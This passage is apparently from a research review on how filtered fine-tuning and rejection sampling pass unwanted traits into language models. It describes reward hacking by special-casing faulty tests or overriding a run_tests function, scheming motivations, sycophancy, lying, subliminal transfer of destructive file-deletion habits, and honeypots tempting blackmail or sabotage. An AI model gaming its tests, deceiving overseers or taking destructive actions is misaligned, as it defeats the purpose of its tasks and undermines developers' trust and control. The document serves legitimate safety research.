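The expectation on the right includes the log-probabilities of only the responses that pass the filter, so maximizing it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the filtered data. The filter is in effect a reward function. If it accepts bad answers, fine-tuning rewards them, just as reinforcement learning would. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same proof and states its main condition, that π can produce only responses that μ can also produce.

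Suppose μ passes 20% of the time on some prompt. Training starts with π equal to μ, so the bound and the true pass rate both start at 0.2. They also have the same slope there, so the first small step of fine-tuning goes, on average, in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning. If the model learns to imitate the kept data perfectly, every passing response becomes five times as likely and the true pass rate reaches 1, but the bound rises only to 0.2 × (1 + log 5) ≈ 0.52. Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from μ.

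Qin and Springenberg's remedy gives more weight to kept examples that have become more likely during training, within limits that prevent extreme weights. Models trained this way did better than models trained normally on the same data, scoring 66.7% on a set of 2024 mathematics contest problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared this method with its own and reported that its own performed better still. Qin and Springenberg describe their weighting as a kind of adaptive filtering, so it could also strengthen selection effects by tending to give larger weights to examples with traits that training has made more common.

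One round of filtered fine-tuning also tends to preserve more variety than reinforcement learning does, including whatever unwanted traits the passing responses have. In reinforcement learning, any model that always passes gets the maximum reward, even if it repeats one answer. Filtered fine-tuning has a single best solution, in which the model produces the passing responses in their original proportions.

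### What is lost with the failures

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write the objective of filtered fine-tuning as

Σ μ(y) · R(y) · log π(y), summed over responses with a positive reward

This form lets some passing responses have larger rewards than others, and its best solution is a distribution proportional to μ(y) · R(y). Dropping the failures makes training stable. If each failure instead gets a reward of −1 and training keeps reusing old samples, the objective can rise without limit as the probability of any one failure approaches zero, and the model eventually breaks down.

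Training only on responses that pass the filter slows progress. On hard problems few responses pass, so most of the computation used to generate them is wasted. The model also stays closer to μ when it has no failures to move away from, so it improves less before the developer must sample again. Le Roux and colleagues instead keep the failures and multiply the influence of each by π/μ, capped at 1, so that a failure's influence fades as the model becomes unlikely to produce it. On grade-school mathematics problems, this method clearly outperformed direct preference optimization.

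Training on failures also helps separate the causes of success from coincidences. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, always with the same opening phrase, and two answers are correct. Under the group-average scoring used for *Olmo 3*, the two rewards and six penalties cancel out, so the phrase doesn't become more likely. Rejection sampling trains only on the two correct answers, and both make the phrase more likely unless the model already uses it every time. Such coincidences would average out with enough samples per prompt, but developers often keep only one or two.

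A single unusual example can have a large effect. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning in which each example has a weight of 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives the response. A response with a probability of one in a thousand therefore has a weight of 1,000. The paper argues that this weighting leads models to overfit rare examples. The weighting also means that a response that passed the filter by chance can change the model as much as one it routinely gets right, or more.

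### Selection for luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied agents that learn to reach a target score by imitating past attempts that reached it. In their simplest example, an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or one of two gambles, and the past data contain each option equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. Among the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the certain reward and one third took this gamble. An agent that imitates them earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17 on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data would not help, because the selected attempts include the gamble's wins but none of its losses.

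Paster and colleagues prove that, for such imitation to work reliably, selecting on the outcome must not change the apparent odds of events the agent does not control. To meet this condition, they group attempts by what the agent did and label each group with its average result. On the gambling task, agents trained on individual results averaged −0.02, while agents trained on group averages earned the full 1.0. In the puzzle game 2048, which adds tiles at random, the scores were 0.57 and 0.81 out of a possible 1.

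A language model that doesn't know an answer can still get it right by guessing. If it picks at random on a four-option question, ten attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The developer keeps that attempt, which might state flatly that the answer is B, and nothing in it distinguishes it from an answer the model knew. Learning to repeat B helps only on this question, but the habit of stating a guess as fact carries over to other questions the model can't answer.

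A filter that keeps only correct answers removes every admission of ignorance. If a model says it doesn't know in half of its attempts at a question and guesses in the other half, and a quarter of its guesses are correct, ten attempts will include at least one correct guess 74% of the time. The training data will then contain many confident answers to questions like this one and no admissions of ignorance.

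Acceptance rates, like the group averages above, offer a partial solution. If the developer keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in at least five of ten attempts, a question on which the model is purely guessing will pass only 8% of the time. But this filter also removes hard questions that the model sometimes solves by sound reasoning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem if wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both earn 0, because a guess then earns 0.25 on average. Admitting ignorance would score better than guessing if each wrong answer lost more than one third of a point. A developer who discards wrong answers cannot apply this penalty, but the filter could accept admissions of ignorance on questions where few of the model's answers pass.

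### Repeated curation

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when users choose the outputs that train the next model. The current model generates K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r measures how much users like that output. The next model learns from the picks, and the cycle repeats.

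Each round multiplies the probability of an output by a factor between 0 and K. When K is very large, this factor is proportional to eʳ, so the odds of one output relative to another change by the same ratio every round. A difference in r of 0.18 gives the ratio of 1.2 used in the table above. With K = 2, the same difference gives a ratio of about 1.09, and after ten rounds a trait that starts at 10% reaches 21% instead of 41%.

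When K is large, curation is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to maximize a reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of curation produce the same model as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β = 1/t. A developer who fine-tunes only on popular outputs is therefore optimizing for popularity, with a weaker penalty each round.

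The average of eʳ, where r is an output's reward, provably rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement is fastest when outputs differ widely in reward, and those differences shrink as the model improves. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions, so two styles both survive only if their rewards are exactly equal.

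Adding the original data back in each round limits this drift. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1.2, if half of each training set consists of unfiltered outputs from the original model, the 10% trait levels off at about 12%. The same mixture also limits the intended change. If half of the original outputs are honest and the filter accepts only honest ones, honesty levels off at 75%. Using reference data that already show the intended behavior avoids this problem, though those data may bring unwanted traits of their own.

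Reference data do not protect against every kind of curation. In an experiment with an image generator, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not counter malicious curation.

What users see may also change their tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to preferences that drift toward the model's typical output. Without reference data, almost any output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences, so the outcome depends on the starting point as well as on what users originally liked best. With enough reference data, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts.

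It is unclear how much curated data a training mixture can contain and remain stable, because the mathematical bound on curation's effect is very loose. Wei and colleagues show that one round of curation can magnify a difference between two models by at most a factor of 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)), where τ measures how sharply users discriminate between outputs. As τ approaches 0, users choose at random and curation changes nothing, yet the bound is still 6. Even then, a stability proof based on this bound can cover only mixtures with less than one sixth curated data. When τ is 1, the limit is below 1%. Mixtures with far more curated data may also be stable.

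### Rare reasoning paths

Selection among correct answers can make a model worse at some problems even as its average score improves. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simplified model of reasoning that treats a solution as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before. Some steps are common and others rare. For example, a model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right or by doing the arithmetic, but it needs the arithmetic to decide whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0.

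In this setting, rejection-sampling fine-tuning provably makes the probability of every solution with a rare step arbitrarily small eventually. Three standard reinforcement learning methods do the same. If every solution to a problem contains a rare step, the model stops being able to solve it.

In a simple example, a model uses a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. Of the problems it faces, 90% need the common method and 10% need the rare one, but the model cannot tell which is which. Before training, it solves 82% of problems. Correct solutions that use the common method outnumber those that use the rare one 81 to 1, so one round of training on the correct solutions reduces the rare method's share to 1.2%. Average accuracy rises to 89%, but the success rate on problems that need the rare method falls from 10% to 1.2%. A second round reduces it to about 0.1%.

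The result depends on the model being unable to tell the problems apart. If it could, training would teach it to use the rare method on the problems that need it, because all the kept solutions to those problems would use that method. Bu and colleagues model this inability by giving all problems of the same type the same step probabilities. They also assume that common methods are correct more often than rare ones. Real models recognize some differences between problems and miss others, so they fall between a model that can't tell the problems apart and one that imitates the kept solutions perfectly.

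In the theory, dropping easy problems, where the common method gains most of its advantage, improves training. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point also helps. Bu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply directly to large language models, which involve many things the theory leaves out.

### What the proofs assume about real training

Most of these results assume that a model can match any distribution exactly. Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data, so a single round may change the model much less than the formulas predict. The change can also be larger than predicted, because a model can apply what it learns to prompts unlike any in the training set. For example, a trait that the filter favored in conversations about homework might appear in medical advice.

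The theory of repeated filtering also assumes that the training outputs come from the model's own normal distribution. Under that assumption, a model that perfectly imitated its training data would not change when trained on unfiltered samples, so any change would be due to the filter. But developers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the less likely one to about 4%. That change is larger than the effect of one round of filtering with a ratio of 1.2, and it occurs before any filtering. Using another model's outputs changes the data even more, because they reflect all of that model's tendencies. An experiment that compares a model before and after filtered fine-tuning therefore measures these effects together with the filter's.

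Filtering can only change the frequency of outputs that the original model already produces. In the proofs, this limit also applies to the trained model, but a real network may combine what it learns in new ways. The filter is also fixed in the proofs, while developers revise their filters, mix the filtered outputs with other data, and add later training stages that can undo earlier changes to the model's behavior.

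### The behavioral selection model

A model can give the same good answer for different reasons, and the reason affects what it will do in new situations. In AI safety research, the behavioral selection model is an informal account of which motivations training is likely to favor. It describes a network as containing many cognitive patterns, computations that make certain actions more likely in certain contexts. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result, such as code that passes its tests. Training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions.

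To apply the account, a researcher draws a graph of causes and effects. In training a coding model, for example, the code determines the test results and a reward model's score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns gain influence over later behavior. The researcher then asks whether acting on a given motivation would increase that motivation's influence. Under rejection sampling, a motivation gains influence if the outputs it leads to pass the filter more often than average.

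Several different motivations can do equally well by this standard. A model might be motivated to get reward, or to do whatever leads to its selection. It might be a schemer, which has some other long-term goal and performs well in training to preserve its influence for later. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits that together earn high scores, with no overall aim. The motivation the developer intended does as well as these only if the filter accepts exactly what the developer wants. For example, if some tests are faulty and the model tries special-casing its code to pass them, the special-cased code passes more often than honestly written code.

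The filter cannot separate these motivations because they can produce the same kept data. Which one a model acquires depends on how likely each was before selection, just as the kept distribution depends on p(y | x) as well as on a(x, y). Training on human text may make ordinary human motives more likely before selection. Some researchers expect scheming because many different long-term goals would lead to it. Others reply that the number of such goals is weak evidence unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about why good performance is useful, which could put it at a disadvantage when training favors quick answers.

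The order of events in training also matters, because a behavior that a model never tries cannot pass a filter, however well it would score. If early training discourages one way of cheating on tests, the model may never discover a subtler version that would have succeeded. The account describes these effects of order poorly, and it gives no rates comparable to the ratios above.

Developers also test models before release, which adds another stage of selection. In one proposed test, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model motivated by reward should accept. A model with the intended motivation should refuse. A schemer should also refuse, because accepting would prompt its developers to retrain it.

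## Experiments that keep only well-behaved outputs

To show what a filter does to a model, an experiment has to compare training runs that differ only in the filter. The runs must share the model that wrote the responses, the prompts shown during training and the number of examples. Few experiments on well-behaved outputs meet this standard. It rules out the best-known one, in which a model learned to cheat from data that contained no cheating.

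### Learning to hack from clean examples

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) studied reward hacking, which means satisfying the measured goal of a task while defeating its purpose. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and its wrong test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. Correct code fails that test, so to pass it the model has to special-case its solution, for instance by returning 20 for exactly those inputs.

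To build the training set, the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the code, and warning that it would otherwise get no reward. A judge classified 28% of the responses under this prompt as hacks. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept one at random from those the judge considered clean. They then looked for hacks the judge had missed and removed two or three. This left 146 examples, none of them special-cased.

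The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on these clean responses with the hack-encouraging prompt removed, so each response seemed to answer an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they left the prompt in place during training, hacking fell.

Both runs used responses that had passed the same filter, so the difference between them comes from removing the prompt and does not isolate the effect of selection. The comparison does show that a filter with no errors can leave in the data whatever made removing the prompt harmful.

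Training on clean responses without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt. One reader of the post called that comparison misleading because a model that learns to hack when told to may mainly be learning to follow instructions, and would then hack less once the instruction was gone.

Another reader suspected that the judge had let hacks through, and even a small share of hacks can matter. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacks made up only 1.2% of about 15,600 training examples, yet they strongly affected how much most of the models hacked in later reinforcement learning. In a set of 146 examples, 1.2% is about two, which is roughly how many hacks the judge missed. But the later training in *Countdown-Code* rewarded hacking, and GPT-4o-mini had no such training. Also, Azarbal and colleagues first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the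 task, where the model picks one of two programs and recognizing the hack doesn't require a judge.

### Reasoning that the filter did not check

Each response contained reasoning followed by code, and the filter checked only the code for hacks. Among the clean examples, 50% of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One passage discussed returning the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, but the code that followed correctly returned the largest.

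Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code. The model thinks about the tests because the hack-encouraging prompt tells it to, but once the prompt is removed, the same reasoning looks like its ordinary way of approaching a problem. A model that thinks about passing the tests on every problem will sometimes write code that games them.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's clean responses. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. In every model, however, it led to more hacking than training with the prompt. The reductions are compatible with the explanation, since imitating data with less hack-related reasoning than a model already produces should reduce its hacking.

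Training on the code alone would be the most direct test. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. Several readers suggested this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable, but the researchers reported no such run, nor one on examples chosen to avoid mentioning tests. Azarbal predicted that halving mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

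### Subliminal learning

The clean responses may also have carried a trace of the hack-encouraging prompt that no reader could see. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it write lists of numbers. They discard every list that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then train another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favorite animal.

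In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved owls came to prefer owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students also became misaligned when they were trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

The meaning of the text seems to matter little. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student model on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary sentences, strictly filtered for faithfulness to the originals. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

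The perfect-labels experiment has the same structure. The teacher is GPT-4o-mini with the hack-encouraging prompt, the student is GPT-4o-mini without it, and the filter removes the visible trait. Subliminal transfer has mostly appeared between copies of one model, so Azarbal and colleagues used their results on other models to test whether it explained the extra hacking. Those models also hacked more, and the researchers concluded that subliminal learning was not the whole explanation. It may still have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. The evidence on transfer between different models is mixed, which makes the test less decisive.

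Askin and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of a filter. A student wrote its own responses and a misaligned teacher scored each token, so that training moved the student toward the teacher. Both versions used the same teacher and prompts, but in one, a judge removed visibly misaligned responses before they could affect training. This discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, yet the student ended up as misaligned as it did without the filter.

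A filter could also transmit a trait through what it discards. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks and threw out every plan containing words such as "delete" or "wipe". A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

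Across three repetitions, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's plans, but at most three plans in 400 for the control teachers. Only 22, 52 and 38 of the biased teacher's 60 prompts remained. Dang and colleagues point out that if the remaining prompts carry the trait, an auditor could approve every remaining example and still miss the signal. In 8 of 10 conditions, students tended to inherit more of the bias when the filter kept less data. That pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.109). It could also arise because a more strongly biased teacher would both lose more plans and pass on more bias.

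Results from larger models are evidence against selection as the main cause. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data, and the bias still passed to the student. Part of the effect in the smaller model was also unrelated to deletion. Students of a control teacher, trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time because training on short plans had taught them to act immediately. When students could investigate before acting, the biased teacher's student still chose a destructive action first 20 percentage points more often than the control teacher's student.

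Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Askin's and Dang's teams both used LoRA, so their results do not rule out this explanation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also used LoRA and found transfer in eight new tasks, but the amount varied widely between traits. In a summarization task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

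### Selection for problems that are hard to hack

A reader of the perfect-labels post proposed an explanation that gives the filter a larger role. Some problems are easier to hack than others, and a response that reasons about hacking is more likely to end in clean code when hacking is difficult. The filter would therefore keep such reasoning mainly on problems that are hard to hack.

Suppose the model writes 100 responses to each of two types of problem, and half of them are hack-minded. The other half never hack.

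| | Hacking is easy | Hacking is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hack-minded responses | 50 | 50 |
| Share of these that hack | 90% | 10% |
| Hack-minded responses left after filtering | 5 | 45 |
| Other responses left after filtering | 50 | 50 |
| Hack-minded share of what is left | 9% | 47% |

Before filtering, half of the hack-minded responses are to problems that are hard to hack. After filtering, 90% are (45 of 50). Hack-minded reasoning always ends in honest code in the filtered data, but a model trained on these data will usually hack if it applies that reasoning to problems with an easy hack.

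The reader predicted, with 80% confidence, that keeping one clean response per problem instead of all of them would at least halve the effect on other models. Azarbal replied that the data set already had only one per problem. With ten attempts, even a problem that often leads to hacking usually yields a clean response, so such problems usually stay in the data.

That reply answers only part of the objection. Choosing one response per problem keeps the two types of problem in balance but does not change which clean responses are available within each type. In the example, with 100 problems of each type, about 9 of the responses kept for easily hacked problems would be hack-minded, compared with 47 for problems that are hard to hack. So 84% of the hack-minded examples would still come from the hard-to-hack problems.

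In the same example, the filter does not appear to be the original source of the harm. Across both types, 28% of the kept responses are hack-minded. A model that learned to reason this way at that rate on every problem would hack 14% of the time, since hack-minded reasoning leads to a hack half the time on average. Hacking would therefore increase in a model that started at 5% and decrease in one that started at 30%, much like the split between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Without any filter, half of the training responses would be hack-minded and the same model would hack 25% of the time. The filter reduces the harm in this example, but it cannot remove all of the hack-minded reasoning that the prompt introduced.

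The experiment also indicates that choosing clean code had some of its intended effect, because training on hacks alone, with the prompt removed, produced the most hacking of any run. To measure the filter's contribution, the researchers would need one more run, trained on a random sample of the prompted responses with the prompt removed. They tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they are almost certain that the mechanism is not why leading models hack today.

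### Resisting temptation for different reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* raises a similar problem in a more realistic setting. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, staged scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on transcripts filtered for good behavior reduced the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

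Selection could have played only a limited role in this. If the model that wrote the transcripts gave in about 22% of the time, the filter kept about 78% of them, so no trait could be more than 1.28 times (1/0.78) as common in the kept transcripts as it was before filtering. By comparison, a filter that keeps one response in ten can make a trait ten times as common. The filter may still have favored scenarios with weak temptations, and its effect was not measured because no model was trained on the unfiltered transcripts.

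Kutasov and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kinds of responses that passed the filter. The judge checked only whether the assistant chose the unethical option, so a response that never considered that option passed as easily as one that considered it and explained why it was wrong. Filtering with the score from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it uses in training from human feedback, worked even worse. The researchers believe this model was not good at judging appropriate behavior in such scenarios.

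They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Misalignment fell to about 3%. The researchers attribute the improvement to more active reasoning about ethics in the new responses.

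The instructions may have changed more than the amount of ethical reasoning. They asked for deference to humans and for transparency, either of which could reduce blackmail by itself. They may also have affected length and tone, or left a subliminal trace. A model with these instructions would probably also resist more of the strongest temptations, so more of the hardest scenarios would have passed the filter. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because results were similar when the researchers limited some of the data sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each. The difference between 15% and 3% therefore shows that the content of well-behaved responses matters a great deal, but not which part of it matters.

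A second data set tested actual rewriting. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to misbehave. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on a much larger set of honeypot transcripts. Without the rewriting step, misalignment rose to 19%, so rewriting reduced it 19-fold. This comparison separates the effect of rewriting from that of filtering, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from ethical deliberation, because the model doing the rewriting had the constitution in front of it and could also correct the advice.

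### Reversing the prompt mismatch

The perfect-labels experiment and Anthropic's experiment with honeypot transcripts both generated responses under one system prompt and trained on them under another. Training increased hacking in the first, where the generating prompt encouraged it, and reduced misalignment in the second, where the generating prompt encouraged ethical behavior. Both filters kept only good conduct, so what the generating prompt encouraged, relative to the training prompt, could explain why the results differed.

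Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method called recontextualization in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. The method generates responses under a prompt that discourages a fault, then trains the model on them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. For example, a developer worried about lying could add "be honest to the user" to the prompt when sampling and replace it with "lie to the user" when training. Honest responses then teach the model to be honest even when prompted to lie, while any dishonest ones teach it to lie only when the prompt allows it.

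In one test, users asked for a piece of work and named a crude measure of success, such as the number of keywords. The researchers sampled 50 responses per request from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the one that scored highest on that measure, and trained the model on it. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, the model learned to game the measure, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. Recontextualization, which uses different prompts for the two steps, reduced gaming below its starting level, even though the filter still selected responses by the same flawed measure.

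The same-prompt runs come closer to isolating selection than the perfect-labels experiment, because no instruction is removed between sampling and training. They would have isolated it fully if the researchers had also trained on responses chosen at random from the 50. The filter also rewarded the fault directly, so the runs provide little evidence about filters that correctly identify good behavior.

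The method also reduced hacking on programming problems with a faulty test, sycophancy in a model trained to please users, and lying in a model whose training used an unreliable lie detector. That detector caught 70% of lies, and the reward model had learned to score an undetected lie above the truth. With a detector that caught 95%, ordinary training did slightly better than the method, with 4.4% deceptive responses compared to 6.0%.

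Recontextualization teaches a model to do something other than what the prompt asks, which can weaken its ability to follow instructions. In the sycophancy experiment, scores on a test of following precise instructions were about two percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Recontextualization also makes it harder for developers to get the model to misbehave on purpose, which they sometimes need to do when debugging a training task.

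*Teaching Claude Why* reports a related result. One of its added prompts instructed the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Putting that prompt before well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment further, as recontextualization would predict.

### Removing the examples linked to a behavior

Changing which examples remain, without changing the prompts, tests more directly what filtering can do. Rosser and Lee (2026) took an Olmo 3 model that had not yet been fine-tuned as an assistant and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviors that appeared to emerge in this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.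 For comparison, they also retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

The experiments tried four ways of ranking examples. In the first, a judge read each example. The second applied a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, the third compared that activity before and after training, and the fourth, which took the most compute, estimated each example's influence from the training gradients. None of the four reliably did better than random removal, except on refusal.

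Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases of emotional validation, with "valid" near a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 10% of the data did not make the model use these phrases less, whichever method was used to choose the data. Removing every bold marker from the training text also did not reduce the share of answers with bold formatting.

The methods can work when a behavior has a clear source. One test set mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on all of it produced misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%, while removing the half that the judge ranked highest eliminated the misaligned answers.

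A model trained only on programming problems showed most of the seven behaviors, even though its data contained nothing about feelings or politics, but its refusals did not increase. When Rosser and Lee supplemented the programming data with the examples most closely linked to refusal, refusal appeared. To explain the difference, they suggest that the model had already learned most of the behaviors as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings out the whole character. On their account, this stage of training taught the model to refuse.

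Another explanation is that every example contributes a little to each behavior, so no small group of examples is responsible. Rosser and Lee consider the first explanation more likely for Olmo 3, whose earlier training already included conversations and reasoning. When they started from an even earlier version of the model, filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for emotional validation. Their models were also much weaker assistants than the published Olmo 3. Only 49% of their answers passed a check for usable replies, compared with 98% of the published model's.

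This design isolates the effect of choosing which examples to remove, because the comparison runs remove the same number. The result suggests a limit on both the harm and the good that selection is likely to do. If removing the 10% of examples most closely linked to a trait changes little, a filter that shifts the frequency of that trait by a few percent may also change little, unless training is newly teaching the trait.

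Other experiments found larger effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had language models predict which of 1,000 ordinary conversations would make a model misaligned. Filtering on these predictions left the least misalignment in all four models tested, though it tied with another filter in one. Removing half of the conversations at random left the most misalignment of the four approaches in three models.

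*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests that filters on visible behavior can work less well than expected because how bad an example looks is an unreliable guide to how much harm it teaches. In its experiment, models trained on harmful advice became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Removing the most influential 20% of examples reduced the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

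### Discarding hacks or penalizing them

In reinforcement learning, a developer who detects a bad response can penalize it or screen it, meaning leave it out of training. Screening is the counterpart of rejection sampling. *Steering RL Training* compares screening with penalties by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The environment had a loophole that let the model pass automatically by defining its own version of run_tests, a function that the answer-checking program called.

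Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 steps with no intervention, it overrode the tests to pass off wrong answers 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it overrode them even though its answer was correct.

The researchers first used a perfect monitor, which compared every answer with the real tests and flagged only wrong answers that passed the model's own version of the tests. Hacking stayed at about 0% when flagged answers were penalized but reached 0.9% when they were screened out, even though no hack had contributed to training. Correct answers that also overrode the tests became more common during the screening runs. The researchers explain that screening removes the hacks but leaves related behavior in place.

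Screening can encourage that behavior. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Half of them override the tests, and a quarter of the answers in each half are correct. Every wrong answer that overrides the tests is a hack.

| | Plain code | Code that overrides the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 | 8 |
| Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Left after screening | 8 | 2 |
| Share correct after screening | 25% | 100% |

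Screening removes responses that are wrong and override the tests, so every remaining response that overrides the tests is correct, even though overriding them does not make an answer better. Removal is a collider because it depends on both being wrong and overriding the tests, so the two become associated among the remaining responses.

Under group-average scoring, the average reward of the ten remaining attempts is 0.4, so each correct answer counts +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. The two overriding attempts contribute +1.2 in total and the eight plain ones −1.2, so training makes overriding more common. If the developer instead keeps all 16 attempts and gives the six hacks a penalty that cancels their reward, the average is 0.25, and each correct answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The overriding attempts, including the hacks, then total zero, as do the plain ones, so training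 makes overriding neither more nor less common.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a selection effect from a filter that makes no mistakes. The model generates and trains on its responses under the same prompt, and the two treatments use the same monitor. However, the effect was small, each condition had only three runs, and screening still prevented nearly all of the hacking that occurred with no intervention.

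The difference was larger with less accurate monitors. Across all levels of accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one of the failed screening runs, the monitor discarded more than half of the responses, which gave the hacks it missed more influence over training. Accuracy alone did not determine the result. Penalties from a monitor that read the model's internal activity eliminated hacking, even though that monitor was right only 80% of the time. Penalties from the perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped left hacking at an average of 15%.

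When the monitor wrongly flags legitimate code, a penalty lowers the reward for that code. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening did about 2% better on the programming problems than models trained with penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later paper on the same work, adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy. It reports that the best interventions kept performance close to that of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, but that results varied considerably from run to run.

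## Experiments that select by confidence, self-agreement or reward score

Filters based on a model's confidence, its agreement with itself or a reward model's score don't require known correct answers, so developers can apply them to almost any data. But a model can have high confidence in outputs that show undesirable behavior, and it can make the same mistake in every attempt.

Africa and Mani, who proved the best-of-k result described earlier, also ran 602 training experiments on consistency training at the UK AI Security Institute. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across repeated attempts, answer formats or versions of a prompt. Some of its methods select among responses and others do not, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effects of selection.

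### Four induced faults and seven methods

The experiments used model organisms, models that researchers train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. In each run, Africa and Mani first fine-tuned an open model until it showed the fault. The faulty model then answered a new set of prompts (500 in the paper's worked example), and a consistency method turned its answers into training targets. Finally, they fine-tuned the faulty model on those targets and measured the fault again.

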